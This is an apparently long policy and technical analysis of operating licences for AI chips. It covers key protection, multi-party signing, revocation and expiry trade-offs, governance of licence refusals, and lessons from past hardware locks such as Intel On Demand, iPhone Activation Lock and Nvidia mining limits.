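Banks and certificate authorities keep their most valuable keys in hardware security modules, tamper-resistant devices that generate a key internally and sign messages without revealing it. If someone opens the case, the module erases the key. Petrie recommends certified modules, strict control over who can enter the rooms where they are kept, and encrypted backups in different regions. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists the use of these modules among the security practices that the designers of most high-performance chips appear to neglect.

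A module stops people from copying the key, but anyone with the right password can still use the module to sign licences. It should therefore enforce limits itself. For the Malaysian shipment, it could reject any device ID that is not on the export office's list and cap the licences it signs each month at the expected number.

Aarne and Petrie suggest another safeguard for updates, a signing device that puts a serial number on everything it signs. Numbering licences the same way would expose any issued in secret. If the device's counter stands at 12,050 and the registry shows 12,000 licences, someone has signed 50 that the registry doesn't list.

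The count would matter most between governments. A state might say that some of its chips had been lost in transit when it had moved them to a secret data centre. Aarne and Petrie think other states would be more willing to believe it if they could verify that nobody was issuing licences for the missing chips. But as Petrie and Aarne observe about updates, proving that nobody has signed would probably take hardware-backed evidence from every device that holds the key, because a signature only proves that somebody did. The backup modules would have to report their counts too.

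Most large signing systems also use more than one level of key. The root key stays offline and signs only certificates for working keys, which do the daily signing. A certificate contains the working key's public half, *w*, and the limits on its use. The chip checks the certificate *c* and then the licence *L*:

Verify(root public key, (*w*, limits), *c*) = true and Verify(*w*, *L*, *s*) = true

If thieves steal a working key, the issuer can use the root key to certify a replacement, which honest owners' chips will accept immediately. But the thieves still have the old key and its certificate, and will keep using both on their own chips. A chip without a trustworthy clock cannot tell that a certificate has expired.

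The chip therefore has to be able to check the limits by itself. In the design that numbers its licences, a certificate could cover only licences 25 to 36, with at most 30 days of computing each. If a diverted chip had already used number 30, the stolen key would give it six more licences, or up to 180 days of computing. Chips that use nonces don't count licences, so they would need a secure clock or a permanent counter to enforce such limits.

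Petrie also suggests separate keys for different batches of chips. If an issuer divided a million chips into 100 batches, one stolen key would expose 10,000 chips. That is still as many as Petrie's silicon lock is supposed to keep from a smuggler, so smaller batches would be better. The keys would also need to be stored in different places, because a thief who reached one of 100 keys in the same module could probably use the other 99.

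### Two signatures out of three

Petrie proposes a stronger defence that requires signatures from several regulators, or from a fraction of them such as two-thirds. Engineers call this a *k* of *n* rule, meaning that a licence is valid if any *k* of the *n* keyholders sign it.

Suppose three organisations each hold one key, and each key has an independent 1% chance of theft over a year. Under a 2-of-3 rule, thieves need at least two keys. The chance that they get them is:

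3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003, or 0.03%

The first term covers the three possible pairs of stolen keys and the second covers the theft of all three. The risk is about 34 times lower than with one key.

The same sum applies to destruction. If each key also has an independent 1% chance of being destroyed, the four possible rules compare as follows:

| Signatures needed | Chance that thieves can forge licences | Chance that nobody can issue them |
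|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1% | 1% |
| Any 1 of 3 | 3% | 0.0001% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| All 3 | 0.0001% | 3% |

Of these rules, only 2 of 3 improves on a single key in both columns. Backups alone are not enough, because keeping three full copies of one key gives about the same odds as the "any 1 of 3" row. The 2 of 3 rule also prevents one hostile member, acting alone, from stopping a chip by refusing to sign or from licensing one.

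The 0.03% figure holds only if the thefts are independent, and in practice they might not be. Suppose all three organisations buy the same model of hardware security module, and a flaw in its software accounts for half of each key's 1% risk. Anyone who finds the flaw gets all three keys. The chance of compromise is then about 0.51%, roughly 17 times higher than 0.03%. If the flaw accounts for only a tenth of each key's risk, the chance is still 0.12%. One contractor with access to all three sites would create the same problem.

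If all three signers rely on one program to show them which chips they are approving, someone who alters that program can collect three genuine signatures without stealing any keys. The cryptocurrency exchange Bybit lost about $1.5 billion in February 2025 after its authorised signers approved a transfer that their shared software had misrepresented. Each signer should therefore use different equipment and staff, and check every request against its own copy of the registry. Three offices of one ministry would probably share too much to act as independent signers.

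To enforce a *k*-of-*n* rule, the chip can store three public keys and check for two valid signatures, which is simple but requires every security block to store and check more. Alternatively, the three organisations can hold shares of one key and use them to compute a single ordinary signature without ever putting the whole key together, so the chip needs only one public key. O'Gara and colleagues list licensing by several parties among the topics that still need technical research.

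### How many signatures a second

Signing would be easy for a firmware lock. A million chips with monthly licences need about one signature every 2.6 seconds. A silicon lock needs far more, because every security block has its own nonce. Petrie assumes 1,000 blocks on each of a million chips and two renewals a day:

1,000 × 1,000,000 × 2 ÷ 86,400 ≈ 23,000 signatures a second

With the 10,000 blocks per chip that he uses elsewhere, the load is about 230,000 signatures a second. If one hardware security module could make 10,000 signatures a second, the issuer would need three modules for the smaller load and 24 for the larger one. A 2-of-3 rule with separate signatures would double the work, which is still modest for a system that controls a million AI chips.

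Restarts are harder to handle, because the average is calculated as if requests arrived evenly through the day. If a power cut hits a site with 100,000 chips, a tenth of the total, all its blocks will need new licences at once. An issuer with just enough capacity for the average load would take 72 minutes to sign them, even if it served no other site.

An issuer could sign once per chip instead of once per block. It would combine a chip's 1,000 nonces into a hash tree, which condenses them into one short number, and sign that number. Each block would receive the signature and about ten further numbers, which it would use to confirm that its own nonce was in the tree. The average load would fall to 23 signatures a second. The blocks would need extra circuitry for the check, which Petrie's estimate of 40,000 transistors per block does not include.

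### Three companies that lost keys

The damage from a lost signing key depends largely on how quickly its owner can reach the machines that accept it.

Nvidia lost two code-signing certificates and their private keys in early 2022. They were for signing Windows drivers, the programs that let a computer use its graphics card, not the firmware inside Nvidia's chips. Both had already expired, but Windows did not enforce the expiry dates and still accepted drivers signed with them, to stay compatible with old software. Within days, the news site BleepingComputer reported that criminals were using the certificates to sign malware. Administrators could block the certificates, but each had to set up a policy to do it.

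In June 2023, Microsoft found that attackers had a key used to sign the tokens that keep people logged in to its consumer services. Microsoft says it began investigating on 16 June, finished replacing the key on 29 June and blocked the last tokens signed with it on 3 July. It could recover in 17 days because its own servers checked the tokens.

The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel that examined the case in 2024, found that the key dated from 2016. Microsoft had stopped replacing such keys by hand in 2021, after the process contributed to a major outage. It feared locking out honest users, so it left an old key in service, which attackers then used. Microsoft has since moved these keys into hardware security modules that replace them automatically.

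The computer maker MSI was in a worse position. In May 2023 the security company Binarly reported that leaked MSI files included firmware signing keys for 57 products and keys for Intel Boot Guard, a form of secure boot, covering more than 100 products. Computers with Boot Guard check firmware against a fingerprint of the manufacturer's key, stored in fuses that can be set only once. MSI could not change the fuses in machines it had already sold, so it could not replace the leaked Boot Guard keys on them. It had told customers to install firmware only from its official website, which was sensible advice for honest owners but would not stop an owner who wanted to install tampered firmware.

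### Replacing a key fixed in silicon

An AI chip with Petrie's security blocks would have MSI's problem by design, because its circuits contain the issuer's public key. Every chip made from the same set of masks, the stencils that print the circuits, would accept the same key for life. A new key for the next batch would require changing at least one mask. Petrie prefers to build the key in because someone could write the wrong one, by accident or on purpose, if it were added after manufacture.

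Manufacturers could prepare for the destruction of a signing key by printing several public keys on each chip. The issuer would keep the matching signing keys in separate vaults and, if a fire destroyed one, switch to another.

Spare keys help much less when a signing key is stolen. The issuer could send a command that burns a fuse and makes the chip reject the stolen key, but while honest owners would install it, a smuggler would not. Storing the public key in firmware has the same weakness, because he could refuse that update too. With either kind of lock, a smuggler with the stolen key could run the chips he already had indefinitely, unless a limit built into the chip stopped him. Preventing theft is therefore more important than recovering from it.

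Splitting one key into shares lets an issuer change the keyholders without changing the chips. The existing members create new shares for the new members, and the public key stays the same. The old members must destroy their shares, because enough old shares would still produce valid signatures. If the public key is in firmware, an update can change the membership directly. Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring different numbers of signatures for different types of update, so an issuer could require two signatures for a renewal and more for a change of members.

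An attacker with a large quantum computer could work out the signing key from the public key, which is on every chip, without needing access to the vault where the signing key is kept. Nobody has built such a computer, but chips sold today may still be in use when someone does.

Signatures designed to resist quantum computers are much larger. In the smallest version of ML-DSA, which the US standards agency NIST approved in 2024, a signature takes up 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for the kind Petrie uses. A renewal for a chip with 1,000 separately signed blocks would grow from 64 kilobytes to 2.4 megabytes. If a block had to store the whole signature while checking it, at the usual six transistors per bit, the memory alone would need:

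2,420 × 8 × 6 ≈ 116,000 transistors

That is nearly three times Petrie's whole block. Ten thousand such memories would still use only about 1.5% of an H100's transistors, and a circuit that processed the signature in pieces would need less. The issuer would also need signing software and modules that support the new method.

None of this would help chips already on sale, because their circuits can check only the old kind of signature. Petrie's mix of block designs would therefore have to include some quantum-resistant signatures from the start. The issuer would have to guard and use a separate key for each signature method.

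The blocks that share a secret key with the issuer avoid this problem, but they make the issuer's vault a bigger target. For a million chips with 10,000 such blocks each, the vault would hold 320 gigabytes of secret keys, and every office that signed renewals for those blocks would need access to those keys.

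## Expiry, revocation and failure

Even an issuer whose keys are perfectly secure will license some chips that it later wants to stop, because an owner may report a theft or investigators may discover that a buyer was a front. Withdrawing permission, or revocation, is harder than granting it because a smuggler will try to keep the chip and the issuer from exchanging messages, whereas an owner who wants a licence will make sure they can.

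### Three ways to stop a chip

An off command fails if thieves keep it from reaching the chip. Requiring a signature on the command would stop vandals from shutting down other people's chips, but Petrie argues that nothing can reliably deliver the command to a chip that is physically shielded, off the internet and in an unknown place.

A revocation list is a signed file containing the device IDs of chips that have lost permission. If an issuer revoked 1% of a million chips and each ID took 16 bytes, the list would be only 160 kilobytes. Repair shops and buyers of used servers could check it before doing business, which would make stolen chips harder to sell openly. A chip could check the list too, but only if someone supplied the current version, and a smuggler could keep supplying an old one. A designer could make the chip stop unless it received a new list every week. The chip would then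 depend on regular messages from the issuer, as it does with an operating licence.

Refusing to renew a licence requires no message, because the chip stops by default. Engineers call this a dead-man's switch, after the handle a train driver must hold down to keep the brakes from coming on. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes expiry as the only reliable way to build a remote off switch, since the owner controls what information reaches the chip.

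The drawback is that communication can fail. A stolen chip keeps running if the command to switch it off is lost, and an honest owner's chip stops if its licence renewal doesn't arrive.

After a theft, an issuer could send an off command in case the thieves connect the server to a network, add the chips to the list so that buyers can recognise them, and stop renewing their licences. Only stopping renewal limits how long the thieves can use the chips if they keep the server offline.

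### How long a diverted chip keeps running

Someone with a diverted chip can use up the current licence and then any others that the chip has stored. If *r* is the time left on the current licence, *s* is the number of stored licences and *d* is the length of each, the chip can run for:

*T* = *r* + *s* × *d*

Take a chip with 7-day licences that has two days left on the current one and three in storage:

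*T* = 2 + 3 × 7 = 23 days

With 90-day licences, 45 days left and three in storage, the result is very different:

*T* = 45 + 3 × 90 = 315 days

The 1,000 chips in the Malaysian example would provide 23,000 chip-days of computing under the shorter licences and 315,000 under the longer ones. The longer licences would give a smuggler's customer enough time for a large training project.

The formula starts when the issuer stops renewing, so it leaves out the time before anyone discovers the diversion, when a corrupt customer can keep renewing. If discovery takes 300 days, the chips run for a total of 323 days with the short licences and 615 with the long ones. If it takes ten days, the totals are 33 and 325. Short licences therefore help most when the issuer hears about a diversion quickly, as it would from an honest owner who has just lost a server.

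*T* also measures running time, not calendar time. Thieves who ran a chip for 12 hours a day could spread a 23-day allowance over 46 days, though they would get no extra computing.

With Petrie's firmware, unplugging the server reduces *r* to zero, so the two examples become 21 and 270 days. A chip that uses nonces has no usable licence left after a move. But someone who takes over a data centre with the power still on, such as an occupying army, could use the full *r*.

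### Stockpiling

An owner can increase *s* by requesting licences and not using them. Petrie calls this stockpiling and warns that it would let owners keep running their chips for longer if the issuer stopped approving licences. Suppose a provider receives one 7-day licence a week for each chip but runs its chips only half the time. After a year it has 26 unused licences per chip, enough for 182 days of continuous use. These licences count clock cycles and have no expiry date, so they would still work long after the issuer stopped approving new ones for the provider.

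As a remedy, Petrie proposes that the issuer demand attestation that a chip has used its earlier licences before signing more. The chip would sign a statement containing the highest licence ID it had used and a nonce from the issuer. If the issuer had signed licences up to number 43 and the chip reported number 40, three would be outstanding. With a limit of three, the issuer would wait until the chip reported number 41 before signing number 44.

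Petrie rates this attestation as only moderately important, below firmware verification and secure memory. That rating seems too low for a lock meant to prevent diversion. Without a limit on outstanding licences, *T* has no upper bound, and a smuggler could collect years' worth of licences before moving the chips.

Nonces prevent most stockpiling, since nobody can collect next year's licences today. But an owner might still build up a large allowance inside a running chip. An owner who requested a new licence every hour could accumulate months of computing in a few days. Petrie's paper on the silicon design does not mention a maximum allowance.

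That allowance would disappear when the power went off, so it would be of little use to thieves who had to move the server. It would be valuable to a provider that expected to lose its permission and meant to keep running the chips where they were. The issuer could refuse extra requests, but it would have to distinguish them from the extra requests that chips send after a restart. Building in a maximum allowance slightly larger than one licence would be simpler.

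### What short licences cost honest owners

A chip with weekly licences needs 52 renewals a year, and each one depends on a network connection, the issuer's servers, an accurate registry and the customer's own software. Petrie recommends licences that last at least several days, so people have time to restore a broken connection. For emergencies, he suggests sending requests and licences by satellite or carrying them on a storage device.

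How many chips stop when the issuer fails depends on when they renew their licences as well as how long the licences last. If chips have 24-hour licences and renew only at expiry, a 23-hour failure at the issuer would stop about 96% of them, assuming expiry times are spread evenly through the day. If they have 7-day licences and renew with two days left, the same failure would stop none.

Renewing early gives an honest owner a reserve, but it also increases the *r* available to a thief. Nonces reduce this conflict because the reserve lasts through a network failure but is lost when a thief unplugs the server. They do not help an owner whose power and network fail together, for instance in a flood, because the chips would restart with no allowance and no way to request more.

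Licences are harder to renew at air-gapped sites, which are cut off from outside networks. *Securing Intelligence*, a report from MIT, recommends isolated AI systems for national defence, research laboratories and critical infrastructure. Someone has to carry each licence in by hand, so weekly licences would require 52 deliveries a year, while 90-day licences would require about four. If the chips used nonces and the round trip to get a new licence took two days, a one-minute power cut would stop the site for two days.

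Stored licences with long terms would be more practical at these sites, but a stolen chip could then run for most of a year. An issuer might accept that risk for a guarded government laboratory that allowed inspections. The risk would be much harder to justify for a new cloud company that said it preferred to stay offline.

Faulty meters and clocks would also stop some chips. A failing sensor could trigger Petrie's safeguard against tampering, which discards the remaining allowance when a chip's measurements disagree. If each chip had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a false alarm on any day, a site with 1,000 chips would have a false alarm about every ten days. A connected chip could request a new licence within seconds, while an isolated chip would have to wait for one to be delivered.

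*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that a firmware licence could also allow a fixed period of clock time. If that period ended on a calendar date, a chip whose clock jumped forward could reject a licence that was still valid.

### The certificate that stopped a phone network

Expiry has already caused large failures in systems whose owners had done nothing wrong. On 6 December 2018, a security certificate expired in software that Ericsson had supplied to O2, a British mobile network. The software failed, and O2's customers lost mobile data service.

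According to *O2 network outage* (2019), a decision by the communications regulator Ofcom, the outage affected all 25 million of O2's direct customers and lasted almost 23 hours. O2's incident team was working within 20 minutes, but finding a working fix took around 12 hours. O2 restored the older 2G and 3G services by 9:30 p.m. and finished restoring 4G at 3:12 the next morning. It brought services back in stages because reconnecting everyone at once could have overloaded the network.

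iTnews' *Expired Ericsson cert causes UK and Japan mega outages* reported that tens of millions of people lost mobile data across O2 and the Japanese network SoftBank, and that the repair involved manual updates. Daffron and Quantrill (2018), in *Expired certificates to blame in O2 outage*, counted more than 11 affected countries. The outage also disrupted London's transport timetable service and some hospital trusts, according to Computing's *Ericsson apologises for O2 network outage* (2018).

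O2 was cut off by accident. Ericsson had written the certificate permanently into its software, and Ofcom found that nobody had told O2 about the risk. O2's acceptance tests did not check for this kind of fault.

An AI chip lock could fail in the same way if the issuer forgot to renew the certificate for one of its working keys. Chips that enforced the certificate's end date would reject new licences signed with that key. The issuer could limit the damage by dividing its chips into 50 groups whose certificates expired in different weeks. A forgotten certificate would then affect 2% of the chips. The issuer could also keep some test chips whose certificates expired a week before the others, so that its own machines would fail first.

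### A mistaken refusal during a training run

Registry errors are a smaller problem than a forgotten certificate, but they would happen more often. A clerk might mistype a device ID, or a repaired server might still be listed as missing. One such mistake can stop a large training run, because its chips work in step.

Consider a run that uses 10,000 chips for 91 days, and suppose the issuer wrongly refuses one renewal in 100,000. Weekly licences would require 13 renewals per chip:

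10,000 × 13 ÷ 100,000 = 1.3 mistaken refusals

If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one during the run is about 73%. With 90-day licences, which would need only one renewal per chip, the chance falls to about 10%. With daily licences, the developer could expect nine errors. Real errors would probably cluster, because one error in a customer's account could affect all its chips at once, so there would be fewer interruptions than this calculation suggests, but each would be worse.

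Developers regularly save the state of a training run so that they can resume after a fault. If they save a run on 10,000 chips every hour, an interruption destroys up to 10,000 chip-hours of work, worth $20,000 at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. Waiting for the chips to work again could cost much more, because the rent on 10,000 idle chips is $480,000 a day.

Early renewal would turn most of these refusals into warnings. If the chips request renewal two days before their licences expire, the customer has two days to get the mistake corrected or move the work to spare servers. The issuer can correct it in time only if somebody there answers the phone at weekends and has the authority to approve a licence.

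For a connected data centre, weekly licences with nonces and renewal two days early look like a reasonable compromise. A stolen chip would stop when the thieves unplugged it, and a chip seized with the power on would run for at most nine days. An honest owner's chips could keep running through an outage twice as long as O2's.

### Who gets cut off, and on what evidence

The technical proposals contain little guidance on how an issuer should decide to refuse a renewal. Petrie treats the question as outside the scope of his 2025 paper. CNAS says refusal would be useful, for example, when an owner acquired a chip in breach of an export agreement or when a user will not take part in a legally required verification process. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that the issuer could approve renewals automatically under normal conditions, but none of these sources sets a standard of proof for refusing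 one.

The evidence needed to refuse a licence renewal should probably depend on what prompts the refusal. If the registered owner reports a theft, the issuer can stop renewing at once, since a mistake would mostly hurt the owner. If a chip fails a location check, a slow network may be the cause, and the issuer could renew for a few days while it investigates. If an investigator merely suspects the owner, a refusal could bankrupt a legitimate company. The US government put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist because of a "significant risk" of diversion. That may be enough evidence to refuse to sell a company more chips, but switching off billions of dollars' worth of hardware it already owns would do far more damage.

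*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* distinguishes between rules that apply to every chip and discretionary powers that an authority can use against one owner. Rules make arbitrary treatment harder. However, a chip cannot detect some grounds for refusal, such as a false statement to the issuer, so the issuer needs some discretion. It could still publish its grounds for refusal in advance and give a reason each time it refuses.

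A location check can create the same discretion. If a chip must reach a landmark server before it will run, whoever controls the landmark can disable the chip by not answering its requests. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests letting chips contact landmarks anonymously or accept landmarks run by several countries.

Warning a smuggler that his licence will not be renewed gives him nothing beyond the allowance he already has, whereas warning him about an off command would give him time to disconnect the chip. An honest owner who receives notice of non-renewal can object while the remaining allowance lasts.

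If weekly licences were renewed two days early, an owner who was refused renewal would have two days to persuade a court or tribunal, which may be too short for an appeal. The issuer could provide temporary licences until the appeal was decided. If that took 28 days, four weekly licences would keep an honest provider in business, but they would also give a smuggler four more weeks of computing. That risk seems acceptable to avoid a wrongful shutdown, at least where the chips are still at their registered site. The issuer could require an inspection as a condition of a temporary licence.

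*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) offers a contractual model for revocation, though it is about AI agents, programs that act on a user's behalf. It proposes contracts that let a user revoke an agent's authority, much as common law lets someone dismiss a human agent. Revocation would cancel every permission derived from the original one, including any that the agent had passed on to other agents. The contract would also determine the legal status of the agent's actions before and after revocation.

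A contract for chip licences could use similar terms. Legal permission to use a chip would end on the date of the notice, even if the chip could run for another 23 days, and anyone who kept using it would be in breach. A licence server at the customer's site would lose its authority on the same date, although the chips would still accept licences it had already issued. Such a contract would matter to a cloud provider with assets and a reputation to lose, but not to a thief.

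Compensation is also unsettled. After the 2018 outage, O2 gave affected customers goodwill credits. Ofcom found that O2 had not broken the rules, but stressed that using an outside supplier does not excuse a network from its legal duty to stay available. It expects networks to have enough contractual control over their suppliers. A cloud provider could hardly demand such control over a government issuer, yet its customers would still expect it to pay for an interruption. One solution would be a compensation fund, paid for by a small charge on each licence. The fund would also give the issuer a financial reason to avoid mistakes.

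### Slowing a chip down

A chip whose licence has expired could slow down instead of stopping. Ansari reports that RAND's version of offline licensing reduces the chip to 1% of its normal performance. At that speed, a smuggler's 2,400 chips would do the work of 24. An honest owner could use the remaining performance to save data and run tests, but not to serve customers.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes a more generous fallback, a permanent set of permitted uses that it compares to a bill of rights. Without a valid licence, a chip could still work in a cluster too small to be dangerous, or run programs that an authority had signed as safe. Most chips that only run existing AI models might then never need a licence, which would greatly limit the issuer's power over ordinary users.

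The fallback to permanent permissions would also make a lock less effective against theft, because a smuggler could sell stolen servers one at a time to people who wanted to run existing models. It would be hard to correct, too. An owner who benefited from a loophole could refuse the update that closed it, and an authority could not withdraw its approval of a program that turned out to be dangerous. The 1% version seems better for export controls, while permanent permissions make more sense for a treaty on large-scale training, where small uses are not the concern.

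### Innocent buyers, bankruptcy and war

A company that buys used servers in good faith could find that the issuer will not license them because an earlier owner diverted them. The buyer could protect itself by paying only after the issuer has transferred the chips to its account. It would then be reasonable for the issuer to honour the transfer even if it later discovered an old theft, unless the buyer had known about it, because otherwise nobody could safely buy a used chip. If an issuer cuts off a corrupt cloud provider, a final licence of a week or two could give the hospitals and businesses that rent its chips the time they need to move their data.

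If a cloud provider goes bankrupt, its administrators will want the chips to keep earning money while they look for a buyer. The issuer could treat the administrators as the temporary owner and keep renewing the licences. If a chip maker goes bankrupt, far more people could be affected, because the issuer may rely on the maker's servers to deliver licences and check attestations, and only the maker can sign new firmware. Governments could require makers to deposit the necessary keys and software with a third party, but this would give thieves another target.

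With stored licences, an issuer could give each owner enough licences for the rest of the chip's life before closing down, if the chip had enough secure memory to record them. Chips that use nonces would need an issuer for as long as anyone ran them.

Sanctions could stop renewals for an owner that bought its chips legally. To protect such owners, the sale contract could promise renewals for a fixed period unless the owner itself broke the rules, but the issuer's government would probably insist on an exception for national security. Petrie notes that regulators could also delay new licences more broadly if someone discovered very dangerous capabilities in an AI system. Chips would then stop working over days or months, depending on how much allowance each had left. This would affect hospitals as well as AI laboratories unless the issuer had arranged exceptions beforehand.

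War makes the choice of licence length hardest. An ally whose undersea cables had been cut would want months of stored licences, but an enemy that captured its data centres could use those licences too. The ally could instead keep an emergency signing key at home, with a limit on how many licences the key could issue, and destroy the key if capture seemed likely.

Under joint control, a keyholder may fail to answer. Ansari lists how to handle such timeouts among the open questions for schemes in which several parties must approve a computation. If chips need every signature and treat silence as refusal, a failure in one capital could stop chips everywhere. If they treat silence as consent, an attacker could get a licence by cutting off the keyholder most likely to object. A 2-of-3 rule can tolerate one silent keyholder, but a war might easily cut off two.

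## What existing hardware locks show

No manufacturer has deployed an operating licence on an AI chip, so nobody has attacked one. But companies have sold other locked hardware for years, and thieves, hobbyists and researchers have tried to get round several of those locks.

How well a lock holds depends partly on who attacks it. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* distinguishes three settings, which O'Gara and colleagues also use. In a minimally adversarial setting, attackers spend little and badly want to avoid discovery. In a covertly adversarial setting, they will spend heavily but still want to keep the attack secret. In an openly adversarial one, they will spend very large sums and don't care who finds out.

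A single AI chip could pass through all three. An honest cloud provider has little reason to attack the lock and a lot to lose if Nvidia catches it. A provider that secretly ships its servers to China might pay for an attack if nobody would notice. Once the chips are in China, where reselling them is legal, the new owner has much less need for secrecy.

### Intel On Demand

The commercial product most similar to an operating licence is probably Intel On Demand, which O'Gara and colleagues cite as an example of chip licensing already in use. Intel sold some Xeon server processors with certain accelerators switched off. An accelerator is a circuit built for one kind of work, such as compressing data or searching a database. Customers could pay once to switch a feature on or pay according to use.

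Lenovo's *Using Intel® on Demand* (2024), a manual for Lenovo server owners, explains the one-time method. The customer receives an authorisation code by email and enters it on Lenovo's website, together with the server's serial number and the processor's own ID. The website generates an activation key for that processor. The customer installs the key and restarts the server.

Much of this resembles Petrie's firmware design. The processor rejects a key made for another processor's ID, and the customer must install multiple keys in the order they were issued. If a processor fails, the customer can enter the old and new IDs and get a key that moves the paid features to the replacement. According to Linux kernel documentation, the processor authenticates activation files with a certificate held in its permanent memory. That memory can fill up. Lenovo lists "not enough" space as a possible installation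 error and tells customers who see it to call support. Petrie's stored licences could fill the memory much sooner, because every renewal uses more of it.

Intel and the server makers controlled the keys, and there seem to be no public reports of anyone breaking the lock. This is only weak evidence that the lock was strong, because customers had little reason to attack it. A company that buys Xeon servers usually wants a warranty and a good relationship with its supplier, and it can buy a better processor if it needs more speed.

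Customers objected to the business model behind Intel's pay-as-you-go chip licensing. Many saw it as paying twice for circuits they already owned, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative*. Intel now appears to have ended the programme, though the evidence is circumstantial because the company does not seem to have announced this publicly. TechSpot reports that Intel archived the project's public code on 10 November 2025 and has removed many of the related pages from its website. HotHardware's *Intel Appears To Kill Pay-To-Unlock CPU Feature Model* adds that the newer Xeon 6 processors don't have the feature.

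Intel On Demand shows that a manufacturer can issue keys for individual processors through its normal sales channels and handle replacements. It provides little evidence about how licence keys affect theft, because a stolen Xeon with no activation key still works as an ordinary processor, and a key bought outright never expires.

### Stolen phones

Phone locks have faced far more thieves. In September 2013 Apple added Activation Lock to the iPhone. Once an owner turns it on, anyone who wipes the phone needs the owner's Apple account password to set it up again. Apple's servers check the password, so Apple and the owner share control of the lock.

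In the 12 months after Apple introduced Activation Lock, iPhone thefts fell by 25% in New York, 40% in San Francisco and 50% in London, according to MacRumors (2015). Officials in the three cities attributed much of the decline to the lock. They were campaigning for laws to require such locks, so they had a reason to interpret the figures in the lock's favour.

San Francisco has the most useful comparison. CIO's *Drop in smartphone thefts after kill-switch introduction* reports that robberies and thefts of all kinds fell by 22% there from 2013 to 2014. If iPhone thefts had simply followed that trend, 78 would have remained for every 100 the year before. Only 60 did:

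60 ÷ 78 ≈ 0.77

iPhone thefts fell by 40%, to about 23% below the level predicted by the citywide trend, and the lock accounts for at most that difference. Thefts of all smartphones fell by 27%, to only 6% below the level predicted by the trend. Some thieves may have switched to other phones. WBUR's *iPhone Kill Switch Reducing Theft* (2014) reports that thefts of Samsung products rose as thefts of Apple products fell, and New York's attorney general thought criminals had learned to pick phones without a lock.

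Some decline in phone theft was also likely anyway, because theft had been unusually high just before. Farrell (2015) quotes survey figures from the magazine Consumer Reports, in which the number of Americans whose smartphones were stolen rose from 1.6 million in 2012 to 3.1 million in 2013.

Comparing phone models partly solves this problem, because a general fall in crime should affect them all. *Reducing Mobile Phone Theft and Improving Security* (Home Office and Behavioural Insights Team, 2014) used London police records of every phone theft from August 2012 to January 2014 to estimate how likely thieves were to take each model. The Behavioural Insights Team, which advises governments on policy, concluded that manufacturers' security features had reduced theft. The records covered only about four months after Activation Lock appeared, so they could not show whether the effect lasted.

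The case that locks deter theft is stronger once their wider spread is considered. From July 2015 California required new smartphones to have a lock switched on by default, and FindLaw reports that the major manufacturers chose to meet the requirement across the United States. By 2016, smartphone robberies in San Francisco were 50% below their 2013 level, according to ABC7 News' *Smartphone theft down in San Francisco thanks to recent state law* (2017). Together, the figures suggest that phone locks deterred some theft, though probably less than the headline numbers imply. They also suggest that a lock on one company's AI chips, or only on chips for certain countries, would push some smugglers towards unlocked chips.

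Thieves still steal locked phones. In Metropolitan Police's *Met Police urges phone manufacturers to fix security issues fuelling thefts*, the London force describes a sample of more than 4,000 stolen iPhones. Activation Lock was on in 70% of them, yet 84% of the sample later connected to Apple's network. At least 54% must therefore have had the lock on and reconnected afterwards:

70% + 84% − 100% = 54%

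A locked phone can contact Apple when somebody tries to set it up, so the reconnections do not show that thieves had unlocked more than half of the phones. A locked phone also still has a screen and camera worth selling. About 80% of the phones that reconnected were abroad, most often in Algeria and China, so somebody evidently thought even locked phones were worth shipping.

Phone thieves do not fit neatly into any of the three settings. Like attackers in the open setting, they care little whether Apple discovers an attack, but few could spend much on opening one phone. The buyer of a stolen AI server has much more to gain from each chip. However, a phone lock depends on the phone contacting Apple when somebody sets it up, while a chip with an operating licence would not need to contact anyone to stop working.

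### Tractors in Chechnya

In May 2022 CNN reported that Russian troops had taken 27 pieces of farm machinery, worth nearly $5 million, from a John Deere dealership in the occupied Ukrainian city of Melitopol. Satellite tracking showed that some of it had reached a village in Chechnya, more than 1,000 km away. When the thieves tried to start the combine harvesters, they found them remotely locked.

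The account came mainly from a Ukrainian businessman whom CNN did not name. It is plausible, since the machines had remote controls and tracking, but public reports do not make clear whether Deere or its dealer sent the command. The businessman also said that the thieves had found consultants in Russia who were trying to get round the lock, and that the thieves could make money from the parts even if the consultants failed. No good public evidence shows how long the machines stayed locked.

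The thieves were working for an occupying army, so they had no reason to hide, but they seem to have had little technical skill. The lock was an off command sent over a network, so it worked only because the harvesters were still connected when it arrived.

### Nvidia's limits on gaming cards

Nvidia has twice limited what owners could do with its gaming cards, and lost control of the limit both times.

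In February 2021 Nvidia launched the RTX 3060 with its speed at mining Ethereum, a cryptocurrency, cut roughly in half. Miners were buying up the supply, and Nvidia wanted to leave more cards for gamers. It later put similar limits on other cards. Nvidia controlled the limits through its own software and firmware. In March 2021 it accidentally released a driver that lifted the limit on some cards, and in May 2022 the mining company NiceHash released software that restored full speed on most of the others.

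Even so, many cards mined at reduced speed for about a year, when mining was very profitable. Ethereum stopped using mining in September 2022, so miners had only four months to benefit from the full unlock. A lock that eventually fails can still be useful if the hardware loses value quickly.

The other limit slowed a type of calculation used in AI. Nvidia restricted some of this arithmetic to half the circuits' full speed on three generations of gaming cards, but not on its professional cards from two of those generations. In October 2026, hobbyists released software that removes the limit on many of the gaming cards, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 20, 30, and 40-series GPUs hacked*.

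The practical gain was uneven. The peak speed of an RTX 4090 doubled, but one owner found that matrix multiplication, the main arithmetic in AI, ran only 12% to 34% faster in a test. A chatbot running on an unlocked card writes its answers at about the same speed as before, because the card's memory limits the speed. The lock had therefore done little to restrain that use. A designer who wanted to slow down an unlicensed AI chip would need to choose more carefully which function to restrict.

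Both limits differ from a per-chip licence in several ways. Every card of a given model had the same fixed limit, with no expiry date, registered owner or issuer to ask for renewal. Millions of people had the cards at home, where Nvidia could not inspect them, and many had a reason to want the full speed. People could share an unlock openly with little risk, and one good program could work for all of these users.

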